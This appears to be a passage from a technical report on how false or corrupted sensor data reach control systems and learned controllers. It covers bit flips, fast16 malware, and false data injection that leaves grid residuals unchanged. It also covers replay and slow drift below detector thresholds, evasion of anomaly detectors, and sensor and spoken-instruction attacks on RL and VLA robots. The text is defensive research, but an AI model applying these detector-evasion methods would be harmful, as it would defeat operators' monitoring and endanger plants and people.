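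The evidence for radiation is indirect. SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle strike. No solar particle storm was under way that day, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely than the solar radiation that Airbus named. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency order in July 2026, does not mention radiation and lists a computer malfunction as a possible contributing factor. It also warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear.

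Particles strike the electronics of every airliner, so the system's design largely determines whether a flipped bit has any effect. EASA attributes the A320's susceptibility to a software update. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners typically have memory that corrects flipped bits, but this does not protect the cache and registers inside the processor. Designers therefore have several computers calculate the same result and take a vote, or have the software keep three copies of each critical value. Daniels, who helped write the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, suspects that the update added a function without enough of these safeguards. This is an informed guess, since Airbus had not published the details and the NTSB investigation was still open in May 2026.

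### Defective chips and disks

Particles cause brief errors in healthy chips, but a chip with a manufacturing defect can miscalculate repeatedly without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips caused by particles. Meta's figure counts faulty devices, and the share of wrong results depends on how often a program uses the defective circuit.

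These chips are hard to detect. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from a large cluster used to train language models. In their experience, the industry's standard tests miss over 60 per cent of defective devices.

The wrong results rarely stand out either. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Only 1.01 per cent of the corrupted results were infinite or "not a number", the special values that software can recognise at once. Fewer than 40 per cent of the bit-flip events involved a single bit, so a test that flips one bit at a time would not reproduce most of them. These measurements come from data centres, but a cloud-hosted SCADA system or a large learned model may run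 on the same kinds of hardware.

Disks corrupt data too, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) collects some older measurements. In 2007, the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes of data over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or roughly one byte in a billion. A 2008 study by the storage company NetApp followed 1.53 million disks for 41 months and recorded over 400,000 checksum mismatches. Disk controllers missed about 30,000 of these, and only routine scans found them. Google has used software checksums against such errors for two decades. However, a checksum only protects data after it is computed, so if a defective processor has already produced a wrong result, the checksum will match that result.

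### Altered records and engineering results

An attacker who can edit stored values may need only one change. Suppose the PLC computes the water level as gain × voltage + offset. Lowering the stored offset by one metre makes every later reading 1.0 m too low, the error that caused the tank to overflow. The sensor and the network still work normally, and every message from the PLC carries a valid authentication code. Editing old logs does not immediately affect the pump, but it can hide an intrusion from investigators or corrupt data that engineers later use to train a model.

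Malware called fast16 was built to falsify engineering results. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Pre-Stuxnet fast16* (2026) describes its discovery by the security firm SentinelOne, which dates it to 2005, several years before the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Fast16 changed the code of high-precision calculation software in a computer's memory, without touching any machinery, so that engineers would save wrong results as genuine. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) describes state involvement as plausible.

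The security company Symantec later matched fast16's targeting rules to versions of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that simulate impacts and explosions. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Fast16 malware targets nuclear explosion simulations*, the sabotage began only when the density of a simulated material exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and reaches 30 only when compressed in a nuclear implosion. An engineer who tested the software on an everyday problem would therefore have got the right answer.

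Repeating a calculation on another computer would normally expose this kind of tampering. But Fast16 also spread through the local network, which made a second computer less likely to give a different result, according to a SentinelOne report quoted in Security Affairs' *Fast16*. The analysts worked from the malware's code rather than a victim's records, so the number of results it falsified is unknown.

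### Telling accidents from attacks

A random bit flip often produces an implausible reading. In the tank, the readings might go from 200 to 72 and back to 200 within a few seconds, although water cannot fall and rise by more than a metre that fast. An attacker would more likely choose a small error and keep it up. But a defective chip can also produce plausible errors for months, so a plausible, persistent error does not prove an attack.

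The timing of errors is often more informative than their number. Ordinary network congestion can drop any packet, while the packets ICS-Sniper drops cluster around the moments when the plant changes state. Fast16 acted only in simulations of interest to a weapons designer. A count of errors would show only a low rate in such cases, so an investigator has to understand the process to notice the pattern.

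Engineers can also compare the outputs of independent computers. Two healthy machines are unlikely to suffer the same random bit flip at the same moment, so voting among three works well against radiation. Voting fails if an attacker infects all three or falsifies the measurement they share, and a shared fault, such as the loose pipe at Taum Sauk, can also defeat it.

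## How can a false reading pass the checks on it?

Voting cannot expose a false measurement that all the computers share, so control systems also check the measurement itself, usually by comparing it with the value a model of the plant predicts. This catches many broken sensors, because a random error rarely fits the model. An attacker who knows the model, or can imitate its output, can choose errors that fit it and so pass the check.

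### The residual and the chi-squared test

The residual r, the measurement minus the prediction, is rarely zero even in a healthy plant, so engineers judge it against its normal scatter. For one sensor and a Kalman filter, the residual's variance is P + R, and the test computes:

g = r²/(P + R)

The system raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the model is right, g follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that g will exceed any given value by chance. For one sensor, g exceeds 6.63 in 1 per cent of genuine readings. With several sensors, the test combines their squared residuals and uses a higher threshold.

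In the tank example, P was 0.04 and R was 0.01, so the residual normally scatters by about 0.22 m. A false reading of 1.0 m against a prediction of 2.0 m gives g = 20 and triggers the alarm. A threshold of 6.63 lets residuals of up to 0.58 m through. It also produces about 860 false alarms a day if the sensor takes one reading a second. An operator who would accept only one false alarm in a million readings, or about one every 12 days, needs a threshold of 23.9, and then even the sudden one-metre error passes. With the same equipment, reducing false alarms means missing more attacks. A better sensor or model would ease this trade-off by reducing the scatter.

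### False data that fit the grid's equations

A power grid has many more meters than unknown quantities, so a single false reading should conflict with the others. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that a coordinated set of false readings need not conflict with anything. They used a common simplified model of the grid:

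z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the state (the voltage angles that determine how power flows) and e is the meters' noise. The matrix H, which depends on the grid's layout and its lines, specifies how strongly each meter responds to each part of the state. The control centre computes the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives accurate meters more weight. The residual is z − Hx̂. The alarm depends on the residual's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

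Suppose the attacker picks any list of errors c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc. The matrices in front of c cancel, which leaves x̂ + c. The new residual is therefore:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is unchanged, so every test that uses it gives the same result as before. The estimate is now wrong by c, an error the attacker can make as large as they like.

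Three meters are enough to show the effect. The first measures x₁, the second x₂ and the third their sum. The true values are 2 and 3, and for simplicity the meters have no noise and equal weights.

| | Genuine | First meter falsified | First and third falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 2.0, 3.0, 5.0 | 2.5, 3.0, 5.0 | 2.5, 3.0, 5.5 |
| Estimate of x₁ | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.50 |
| Estimate of x₂ | 3.00 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
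| Length of residual | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

Falsifying only the first meter makes the readings contradict each other, and the estimator spreads the discrepancy over all three. Also falsifying the third meter by the same amount removes the discrepancy, because a real rise of 0.5 in x₁ would have caused the same changes in those two readings.

With m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find such a combination, but far fewer are often enough. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer article under the same title, simulated the attack on five standard test grids and needed four meters in each, even in the largest, which has 1,122 meters. Four were enough because each meter responds only to nearby parts of the grid, so some state variables affect just four meters. The attack is harder for someone who cannot choose which meters to compromise. With a random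 30 per cent of the meters, the chance of finding a workable combination was about 60 per cent in the largest grid and 10 per cent in the next largest.

The attacker also needs the current H, which changes whenever a line goes out of service and which power companies normally keep inside their control centres. If the attacker's version is wrong, the mismatch shows up in the residual and grows in proportion to the attack. In the three-meter example, an attacker who believes that the third meter responds to only 0.8 of x₁ will add 0.4 to it instead of 0.5, which leaves a residual of 0.06.

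A false reading can pass the check if the residual it leaves is below the threshold. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this tolerance even when no perfect combination of false readings exists, although the error in the estimate then has an upper limit. They caution that their linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the attack's effect there, and that experienced operators might notice something odd.

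### Replay and slow drift

An attacker who doesn't know the equations can still replay recorded sensor readings, as on the four-tank rig. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, a 2009 paper by Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, compares this to intruders replaying old security video during a break-in. Readings recorded while the plant runs steadily contain real noise and agree with one another, so they pass the residual test about as easily as they did the first time. The filter's estimate may not match the recording when the replay starts, but it normally moves towards the recorded values within a few readings.

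A recording can be detected because it does not respond to new commands. If an operator raises the tank's target to 2.2 m, the model predicts a rising level while the recording stays at 2.0 m. Some defenders add small secret variations, called a watermark, to the commands to provoke such a mismatch.

A slow drift can pass the check even on a single sensor. If an attacker makes the tank's level sensor drift by one centimetre per reading, the filter's estimate moves at the same rate once K times the residual equals one centimetre. After 100 readings the measurement is wrong by a metre, but with K at 0.8 the residual settles at an average of only 1.25 cm, which is small compared with the normal scatter of 22 cm.

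False readings are harder to hide from detectors that also use earlier readings. A windowed chi-squared test adds up g over several readings, and a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test keeps a running total of the amounts by which the residuals exceed their usual level. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) compares such detectors by the damage an attacker can do without ever triggering them, and measures how much they improve on a test of single readings.

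In the tank example, an attacker who knows the filter exactly can hold the residual just under 0.58 m and shift the estimate by 0.46 m per reading. A test over a window of ten readings, with the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate, cuts the shift to 0.27 m per reading. But the one-centimetre drift remains hard to catch. Even a test that averaged the residuals would need about 2,900 readings to show an offset of 1.25 cm clearly, and the tank would overflow long before then.

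How large an error a hidden attack can cause also depends on the plant. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) studies how an attacker could destabilise a control loop that uses a Kalman filter by corrupting only some of its sensors. According to *Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, 2023), which summarises this line of work, the error can grow without limit if the plant is unstable and the attacker controls the sensors that register the unstable motion. A pole balanced on a cart falls by itself once it tilts, so the attacker only has to hide the tilt. If disturbances die out in a plant, the attacker has to keep disturbing it, and the alarm threshold limits how strongly. The tank lies between these cases because water stays at whatever level the pump leaves it, so small errors add up.

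### False readings from a learned model

An attacker who can watch the plant for a while can learn to imitate it. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analysed this for a plant that follows x' = Ax + u + w, where w is a random disturbance. The attacker records the state and the commands for L steps and uses them to compute an estimate Â of A. The attacker then takes over both directions of communication, sending harmful commands to the plant and sending the controller readings v from an imaginary plant:

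v' = Âv + u + w̃

The term w̃ is artificial noise with the same variance as the real disturbance. The controller knows A, so it subtracts Av + u from each new reading and expects only noise to remain. What remains is:

v' − Av − u = w̃ + (Â − A)v

The attack's only trace is the error in the attacker's model multiplied by the false reading. If the attacker's model, Â, equals the true model, A, the imaginary plant behaves exactly like the real one and no test can distinguish them.

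The detector in this analysis checks whether the variance of the remainder is close to that of the normal disturbance. In one simulated example, A was 1 and the attacker passed if Â was within about 0.3 of A. For these settings, the researchers' formula gives a minimum success rate of roughly 80 per cent after 50 observations and 98 per cent after 100. In the simulations, an attacker who had learned from eight observations did better than one who replayed a recording of 20.

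An attacker needs a better model to stay hidden for longer. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) proved in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* that the learning time must grow in proportion to the time the attacker wants to remain undetected. Each false reading adds evidence against the attacker. How much it adds depends on the squared error in Â, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations. Larger control signals help the defender because they increase v, which magnifies the trace.

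Both analyses assume a linear plant and an attacker who can read and replace every sensor signal and every command. Khazraei relaxed some of these assumptions by training neural networks to generate false measurements for nonlinear systems. At runtime, the networks use only part of the information that the controller has. The tests covered a simulated pendulum, car and drone.

*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* describes attackers by their knowledge of the system, the signals they can read and the signals they can change. The four routes compare as follows.

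| Route | Knowledge of the plant | Signals to read | Signals to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated false data in a grid | Current H | None | Every meter that the false state would affect |
| Replay | No equations, but a period of steady operation | Sensors, in advance | Nearly all sensors that could contradict each other, plus some way to disturb the plant |
| Slow drift | Rough idea of the alarm threshold | None | One sensor, if no other measures the same quantity |
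| Learned model | Form of the equations; the numbers come from observation | All sensors and commands | All sensors and commands |

### Attacks that exploit symmetry

A car on an open road drives the same way if it starts three metres further to the left. This shift is a symmetry, a change that leaves the equations of motion unchanged, so a shifted position reading can look plausible. In *How Sensor Attacks Transfer Across Lie Groups*, Alisic and Amin (2026) used the mathematics of continuous symmetries to work out when a false offset learned on one drive will also work on another. The offset has to commute with the motion, meaning that shifting the car and then driving must lead to the same place as driving and then shifting it.

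If a car starts at the origin facing east and drives 10 m straight ahead, a false offset of 3 m to its left puts the false position 10 m east and 3 m north, whether the offset is applied before or after the drive. The order matters if the car instead makes a quarter turn to the left with a radius of 10 m. If the offset is applied first, the false position starts 3 m to the left and ends up 10 m east and 13 m north. The real car ends up 10 m east and 10 m north, facing north, so applying the offset after the turn puts the false position 7 m east and 10 m north. The two false positions are about 4 m apart, and that gap can appear in the residual.

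During a steady turn, the only offsets that still commute are those along the car's own path. In the researchers' simulation, one such offset placed the car 3 m ahead and rotated it by about 13 degrees, where it would be a fifth of a second later. They then added a sideways error of 0.28 m to represent an attacker with imperfect knowledge, and the resulting deviations stayed below the 5 m alarm threshold. Their theory suggests that an attacker's errors can badly distort the physical effect of an attack while making the attack only slightly easier to detect.

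A defender could use this result by changing the manoeuvre, for example by turning, so that the attacker's offset no longer fits. If the car has both a satellite receiver and LiDAR, the attacker must also know which way the car is facing to keep the two consistent. The evidence so far comes from a simulated vehicle, and the researchers have not yet extended the theory to closed loops in which an attacker falsifies sensors and actuators together.

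### How well learned detectors score

Learned anomaly detectors also test a residual, but a trained network supplies the expected readings. An autoencoder, for example, compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and rebuilds the readings from them. It raises an alarm when the rebuilt readings differ greatly from the originals.

Much of the data comes from two testbeds in Singapore. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small six-stage treatment plant. According to *SRLR* (2025), the SWaT dataset covers 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, and about 12 per cent of the test readings were taken during attacks. WADI (Water Distribution) adds a network of pipes.

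*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on both. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacked readings that raise an alarm). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | F1 on SWaT | F1 on WADI |
|---|---|---|
| PCA (classical statistics) | 0.651 | 0.395 |
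| USAD (autoencoder) | 0.795 | 0.542 |
| GDN (network with a learned graph of the sensors) | 0.810 | 0.570 |
| TranAD (transformer) | 0.825 | 0.602 |
| The researchers' own method (Kalman filter) | 0.832 | 0.615 |

The best-performing detector uses a linear model rather than a neural network. It fits the model to normal data, runs a Kalman filter and checks whether the last 60 residuals have the usual averages and correlations. It raised an alarm 43.5 seconds into a slow manipulation of SWaT's water level that lasted more than eight minutes, compared with 88 seconds for TranAD. The researchers argue that a network trained to reproduce its input can also learn to reproduce subtle false data, which then leave only a small residual. WADI is harder partly because three of its 15 attacks are smaller than the normal noise.

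These scores would look worse in a real plant, where attacks are rare. TranAD has a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.772 on SWaT, which means it flags about 1.4 per cent of normal readings. If attacks took up 0.1 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent, about 19 of every 20 alarms from the same detector would be false.

Normal operation also changes. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined the residuals of five detectors on the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets. For SWaT, they set an alarm threshold that 1 per cent of normal training readings exceeded. On later data, 78 to 80 per cent of normal readings exceeded it for four of the detectors. The fifth, GeCo, which derives explicit process equations from normal data, stayed close to the intended rate, at 1.3 per cent. Refitting the description of normal residuals to recent data helped in some cases, but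 it can also make a long attack count as normal.

They also measured how often a randomly chosen attacked reading had a more unusual residual than a randomly chosen normal one. The average over all 15 combinations of detector and dataset was 0.751, where chance would give 0.5, and TranAD's residuals on SWaT scored only 0.428. That score is hard to reconcile with TranAD's strong result in the other comparison, but the two teams used different measures, and Shi and colleagues applied the same formula to all the residuals instead of using each detector's own score. They also avoided point adjustment, a common practice that counts an entire attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it.

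### What changes when the attacker knows the detector

The attacks in these datasets are fixed recordings that were not designed to fool the detectors researchers now test on them. An adaptive attacker adjusts other readings besides the false one until the residual falls below the threshold. Each attack hidden this way turns a detection into a miss, which lowers recall, while the false alarms on normal data remain.

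*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises two of the best-known measurements, both from 2020. Zizzo and colleagues could falsify an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors and hide real attacks from a detector that used a recurrent network to predict SWaT's readings. Erba and colleagues found that replaying recorded readings worked poorly when the attacker controlled less than 95 per cent of the monitored values, presumably because the recorded readings no longer matched the live ones. Their own method did better with partial control because it learned relationships between sensors from data and made the false values fit them. It needed no access to the detector, worked against three kinds of neural network and ran in real time on an industrial testbed.

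An attacker can also send different false values to the controller and the detector. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes such an attack on a water distribution system with an autoencoder. The attacker sent one false reading to the PLC to cause harm and another to the detector to look normal. The attacker must control the two data paths separately, so this attack is impossible if the detector receives exactly the same data as the controller.

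In *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023) excluded attacks that assume full knowledge of the detector from their survey because they considered them less realistic in practice. They also point out that false values must stay within physical limits, such as the highest level a tank's gauge can show. Both attacks from 2020 require the attacker to rewrite values from field devices. The newer attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* leaves every value intact and changes only the time at which network observations reach the detector.

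## What weaknesses does a learned controller add?

A false reading that passes every check does harm only when it changes what the controller does. In the water tank, the error in the level equaled the error in the reading. In more complicated machines, a small error can have a much larger effect because a learned policy may respond to it with a completely different action. In what researchers call an observation attack, the attacker changes the policy's inputs but not the policy itself or the physical state.

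### A decision process with false observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, modeled these attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, a machine is in some state s, a policy π picks action a with probability π(a|s), and the machine receives a reward and moves to a new state. The value V(s) is the average total reward from s onwards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

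The analysis adds an attacker who replaces the true state s with a false state ν(s). The policy picks its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the reward and the next state still depend on s. The attacker must choose ν(s) from B(s), a set of states close to s, such as all positions within a metre of it. The attacker always picks the most harmful state in that set, whereas ordinary sensor noise would scatter over it at random. The analysis assumes that this choice depends only on the current state, so it does not cover slow drift or replay, where the false value also depends on time.

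In a toy example with three states, the policy that gets the most reward when readings are accurate gets none once an attacker makes each state look like one of the others, because it then takes the wrong action in every state. A policy that acts at random gets less reward when readings are accurate, but the attack does not reduce its reward because its actions do not depend on the readings. Zhang and colleagues also proved that under the worst attack there may be no policy that is best in every state, so increasing the reward from one state can mean accepting less from another.

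For any given policy, however, the loss has an upper limit:

largest loss of value ≤ α × D

D is the largest change in the policy's action distribution that the attacker can cause by replacing any true state s with a false state from B(s). The measure of change is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the probabilities of all actions stay the same and 1 if the two distributions have no action in common. With only two possible actions, it is simply the change in the probability of either one. The constant is:

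α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R

where R is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. If the policy acts almost the same way throughout each neighbourhood, D is small and the attacker can achieve little.

The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, α is 19,802, but values always lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the value by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.01, meaning that no allowed falsification shifts the action probabilities by more than about one percentage point. With γ = 0.9, the cut-off is about 0.11. The bound is more useful for identifying what makes a policy vulnerable than for predicting how much damage an attack would do.

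### A steep and a flat policy

Suppose the tank's policy decides at each step whether to run the pump, and the attacker can shift the level reading by at most 5 cm. A steep policy always runs the pump below 1.95 m and never above 2.05 m, and the probability falls linearly in between. A flat policy spreads the same drop between 1.0 m and 3.0 m.

| | Steep policy | Flat policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pumping at a true reading of 2.00 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
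| Chance of pumping at a false reading of 1.95 m | 1.0 | 0.525 |
| Change in the action distribution (D) | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The bound on the loss is 20 times higher for the steep policy than for the flat one. The flat policy is a poor controller, though, because it still runs the pump a quarter of the time when the water is half a metre too high.

The steep policy would do little harm in this tank. It would stop pumping once the false reading rose past its threshold, and the water would settle a few centimetres too high. Steepness is dangerous when a wrong action cannot be undone. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong position and hits a wall.

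### Why learned policies may be more fragile

No controller responds more sharply than an on-off thermostat, but an engineer knows the threshold at which it switches. A neural network with many inputs can be sensitive to some combinations of them and insensitive to others, so its sharp responses are harder to find. Suppose an action depends on the sum of 130 inputs, and each can be off by 0.1 in either direction. Random errors mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1.1 (0.1 times the square root of 130). An attacker who chooses the direction of every error can make them add up to 13. A policy can therefore tolerate random noise well and still fail under an attack whose individual errors are the same size. The tank's formula has only one input, so an attacker cannot combine errors in this way.

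Training can also teach a policy to rely on whichever input best predicts the right action. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) cites earlier work in which robots relied so heavily on the reported position of their own arm that they continued a task after the camera showed it had failed. *RIPA* (2026) fed false LiDAR summaries to robots run by language models. One version reported close obstacles in seven of the eight directions around the robot, contradicting its actual surroundings. These attacks succeeded every time, which suggests that the controllers did not compare the summary with other sensors or earlier readings.

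False measurements may also look unlike anything in the training data, and a network's output on such inputs is hard to predict. Training on disturbed data helps mainly against the kinds of disturbance it includes. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues tested robot policies under 17 disturbances and found that policies hardened against visual changes were no more robust to changes in their instructions or actions.

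Errors can grow from step to step, because a wrong action puts the machine in an unfamiliar position where the next action is more likely to be wrong. According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the perception software in AI-controlled robots rarely passes its uncertainty on to the planning and control software, so the robot may move at full speed on a doubtful reading when it should slow down and look again. A classical Kalman filter at least computes its own uncertainty, although a falsified sensor makes that figure wrong too.

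How much these weaknesses matter in practice depends on what an attacker must know to exploit them. Two experiments from 2026 tested attackers who had no access to the policy's code.

### Learning an attack from safe behaviour

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn reward while keeping safety violations below a limit. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether recordings of such a policy behaving safely are enough to attack it. For each policy, they used 20 recorded runs and a simulator of the same task.

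The attacker trains three models before the attack. The first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The second scores how much a situation differs from those in the safe recordings. The third is a substitute for the real policy, whose internals the attacker cannot see. At every step, the attacker's software searches for a small change to the observation that would make the substitute choose an action leading to a situation with a high difference score. It then sends the altered observation to the real policy. The method works only if the real policy and the substitute respond similarly to the change.

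The tests covered two simulated car tasks, two drone tasks and a driving simulator. In one car task, each run lasted 300 steps, and a violation meant leaving a corridor or driving too fast. The average run had 0.1 violations without an attack and 257 at the largest permitted change to the measurements. The attack caused more violations than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and permitted change. The three exceptions were all at the smaller changes, so the attack may not do more harm than noise when the permitted change is small.

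The reward often did not reveal violations. In the driving simulator, it fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 while the average number of speeding violations rose from 0.01 to almost 12, so an operator who monitored only how well the car did its job would have noticed little wrong.

Keeping the recordings secret may not help much either. The attack worked about as well with recordings of a different policy trained for the same task. Across 11 pairs of policies, the median number of violations was 1.03 times the number with the victim's own recordings.

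The researchers then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its software compresses each camera picture into 128 numbers, and the policy steers using these plus the measured speed and turning rate, for 130 inputs in total. The attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after about 93 steps. The robot stayed on the track in all five runs with random changes within the same limit, and in all 20 runs with unmodified inputs. The difference is consistent with errors in the 130 inputs adding up when they are aligned, but five random runs are too few for a precise comparison.

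This experiment assumed an intruder inside the robot's perception software who can read and rewrite all 130 numbers at each step. This kind of attack, called false data injection, is much harder to arrange than shining a light at the camera. The researchers did not try to produce the same changes through the camera lens, where an attacker could not set each number separately.

They also found that policies trained to keep their actions steady under small input changes suffered fewer violations, which gives some support to the idea behind the bound. The best of these policies cut the violation figure on one car task from 96.8 to 0.8. Such training can reduce performance under normal conditions.

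### Phantom cars at a traffic light

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, studied an attacker with far less access. In their simulation of a real four-way junction in Cologne, a learned policy chooses every ten seconds which lanes get a green light. Its inputs, which the vehicles report by radio, are the queue length and the first car's waiting time in each of eight lanes.

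The attacker sits on one approach road and knows only the reports from that road and the signal phases the controller picks. The attacker can add phantom cars to the road's two queues but cannot remove real cars or change the other roads' reports. The attacker uses the reports and signal phases to train a network to imitate the controller. This network predicted the controller's choice correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a network given data from the whole junction.

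Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds. False reports raised it as follows, in seconds.

| How the attacker chose the false queues | Up to 10 phantom cars per lane | Up to 20 phantom cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| With an imitation of the controller, trained on one road | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| With an imitation trained on the whole junction | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always reporting the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |

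Most surprisingly, an attacker who knew nothing about the controller and simply reported the longest allowed queue (last row) did at least as much harm as one who trained a network. Even access to the controller's weights hardly helped. An attacker who could also falsify every other input raised the wait to 56 seconds, so being restricted to one road limited the damage far more than not knowing the policy did.

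Ten phantom cars per lane slightly reduced the wait on the attacker's own road, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, but raised the wait on the other roads from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The attacker's road had a green light 66 per cent of the time instead of 46. A driver could use the attack to get through the junction faster, and someone who wanted to block a particular road could do so from a different one.

The policy gives more green time to a road with a long queue, as its designers intended, and this would have been right if the queue had been real. A hand-written rule that responds to reported queues would have much the same problem with false reports. Saleh and colleagues list an earlier attack that used falsified vehicle reports against a signal controller without reinforcement learning.

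The researchers also tested a fixed-time controller, which changes the lights on a set schedule and so cannot be affected by false reports. Its average wait was 38.9 seconds. The learned controller's average wait was shorter, even under attack with 20 phantom cars per lane. At this junction, switching to fixed timing would therefore have removed the vulnerability but made drivers wait longer than they did under attack. A conventional controller that responds to queues would be a fairer comparison, but the study did not include one.

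The attack also worked on five separately trained controllers and in traffic 20 per cent lighter or heavier. But the test covers one simulated junction and assumes that the attacker can make the system count many cars that do not exist. A single vehicle with one valid identity might not be able to do that.

### Robots run by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as a request to put a block in a bowl, and outputs movements for a robot arm. Because one network handles both perception and control, there may be no intermediate list of detected objects for an engineer to check.

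*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots that use foundation models, found that 29 of 58 recorded attacks began with the sensors or images. It cautions that researchers have tested these attacks more thoroughly on digital images than in the physical world, where an attack has to keep working as the robot moves and the angle, distance and light change.

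In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated eight known physical attacks, six on cameras and two on microphones, against four vision-language-action (VLA) models. They then attacked a real robot arm with lasers, a projector, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the models' internals.

The table gives results for two of the models. The simulated figures are success rates on short tasks under the strongest camera attacks. The real-arm figures come from ten attempts at picking up and placing a block.

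| Attack | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | π0, simulated | π0, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 8/10 | 96.8% | 10/10 |
| Laser blinds the camera | 87.8% | 0/10 | 57.0% | 0/10 |
| Projected image | 98.4% | 1/10 | 97.8% | 1/10 |
| Coloured strips from interference | 98.2% | 0/10 | 97.8% | 6/10 |
| Picture cut and wrongly joined | 96.4% | 0/10 | 95.2% | 0/10 |
| Coloured strips from a laser | 95.4% | 0/10 | 94.0% | 3/10 |
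| Blur caused by ultrasound | 90.8% | 0/10 | 82.0% | 1/10 |
| Spoken instruction drowned out | 61.2% | 7/10 | 27.6% | 0/10 |
| False spoken instruction added | 7.0% | 0/10 | 91.6% | 9/10 |

For most of the camera attacks in the table, the simulated and physical results differ sharply, although Lu and colleagues describe them as closely aligned. With a projected image in view, both models almost always succeeded in simulation and almost always failed on the real arm. One possible reason is that the models had only an hour of training data from that arm. Another is that the simulated tasks in the table are fairly easy. On longer simulated tasks, the strongest blur cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 94.5 to 10.2 per cent. Whichever reason is right, a high score in simulation is weak evidence that a robot will tolerate a physical attack.

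In the microphone tests, a model's reliance on the voice channel depended on the task. If each scene in the training data came with only one instruction, the model could often infer the task from the picture alone, and drowning out the voice made less difference. If the same scene allowed several tasks, drowning out the voice cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.9 to 10.2 per cent. The false instruction, which told the robot to ignore its orders and stay still, usually made OpenVLA-OFT fail its task. π0 mostly carried on, perhaps because it is less sensitive to wording in general. The researchers suggest that training OpenVLA-OFT to follow instructions closely made it more vulnerable.

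The original OpenVLA was the most fragile of the four models. Even the weakest simulated blur cut its success rate on the short tasks from 84.7 to 3.4 per cent. The later models may have done better partly because they combine images from several cameras. The attacks made the real arm drop objects, grasp the wrong ones, hit its surroundings or move erratically.

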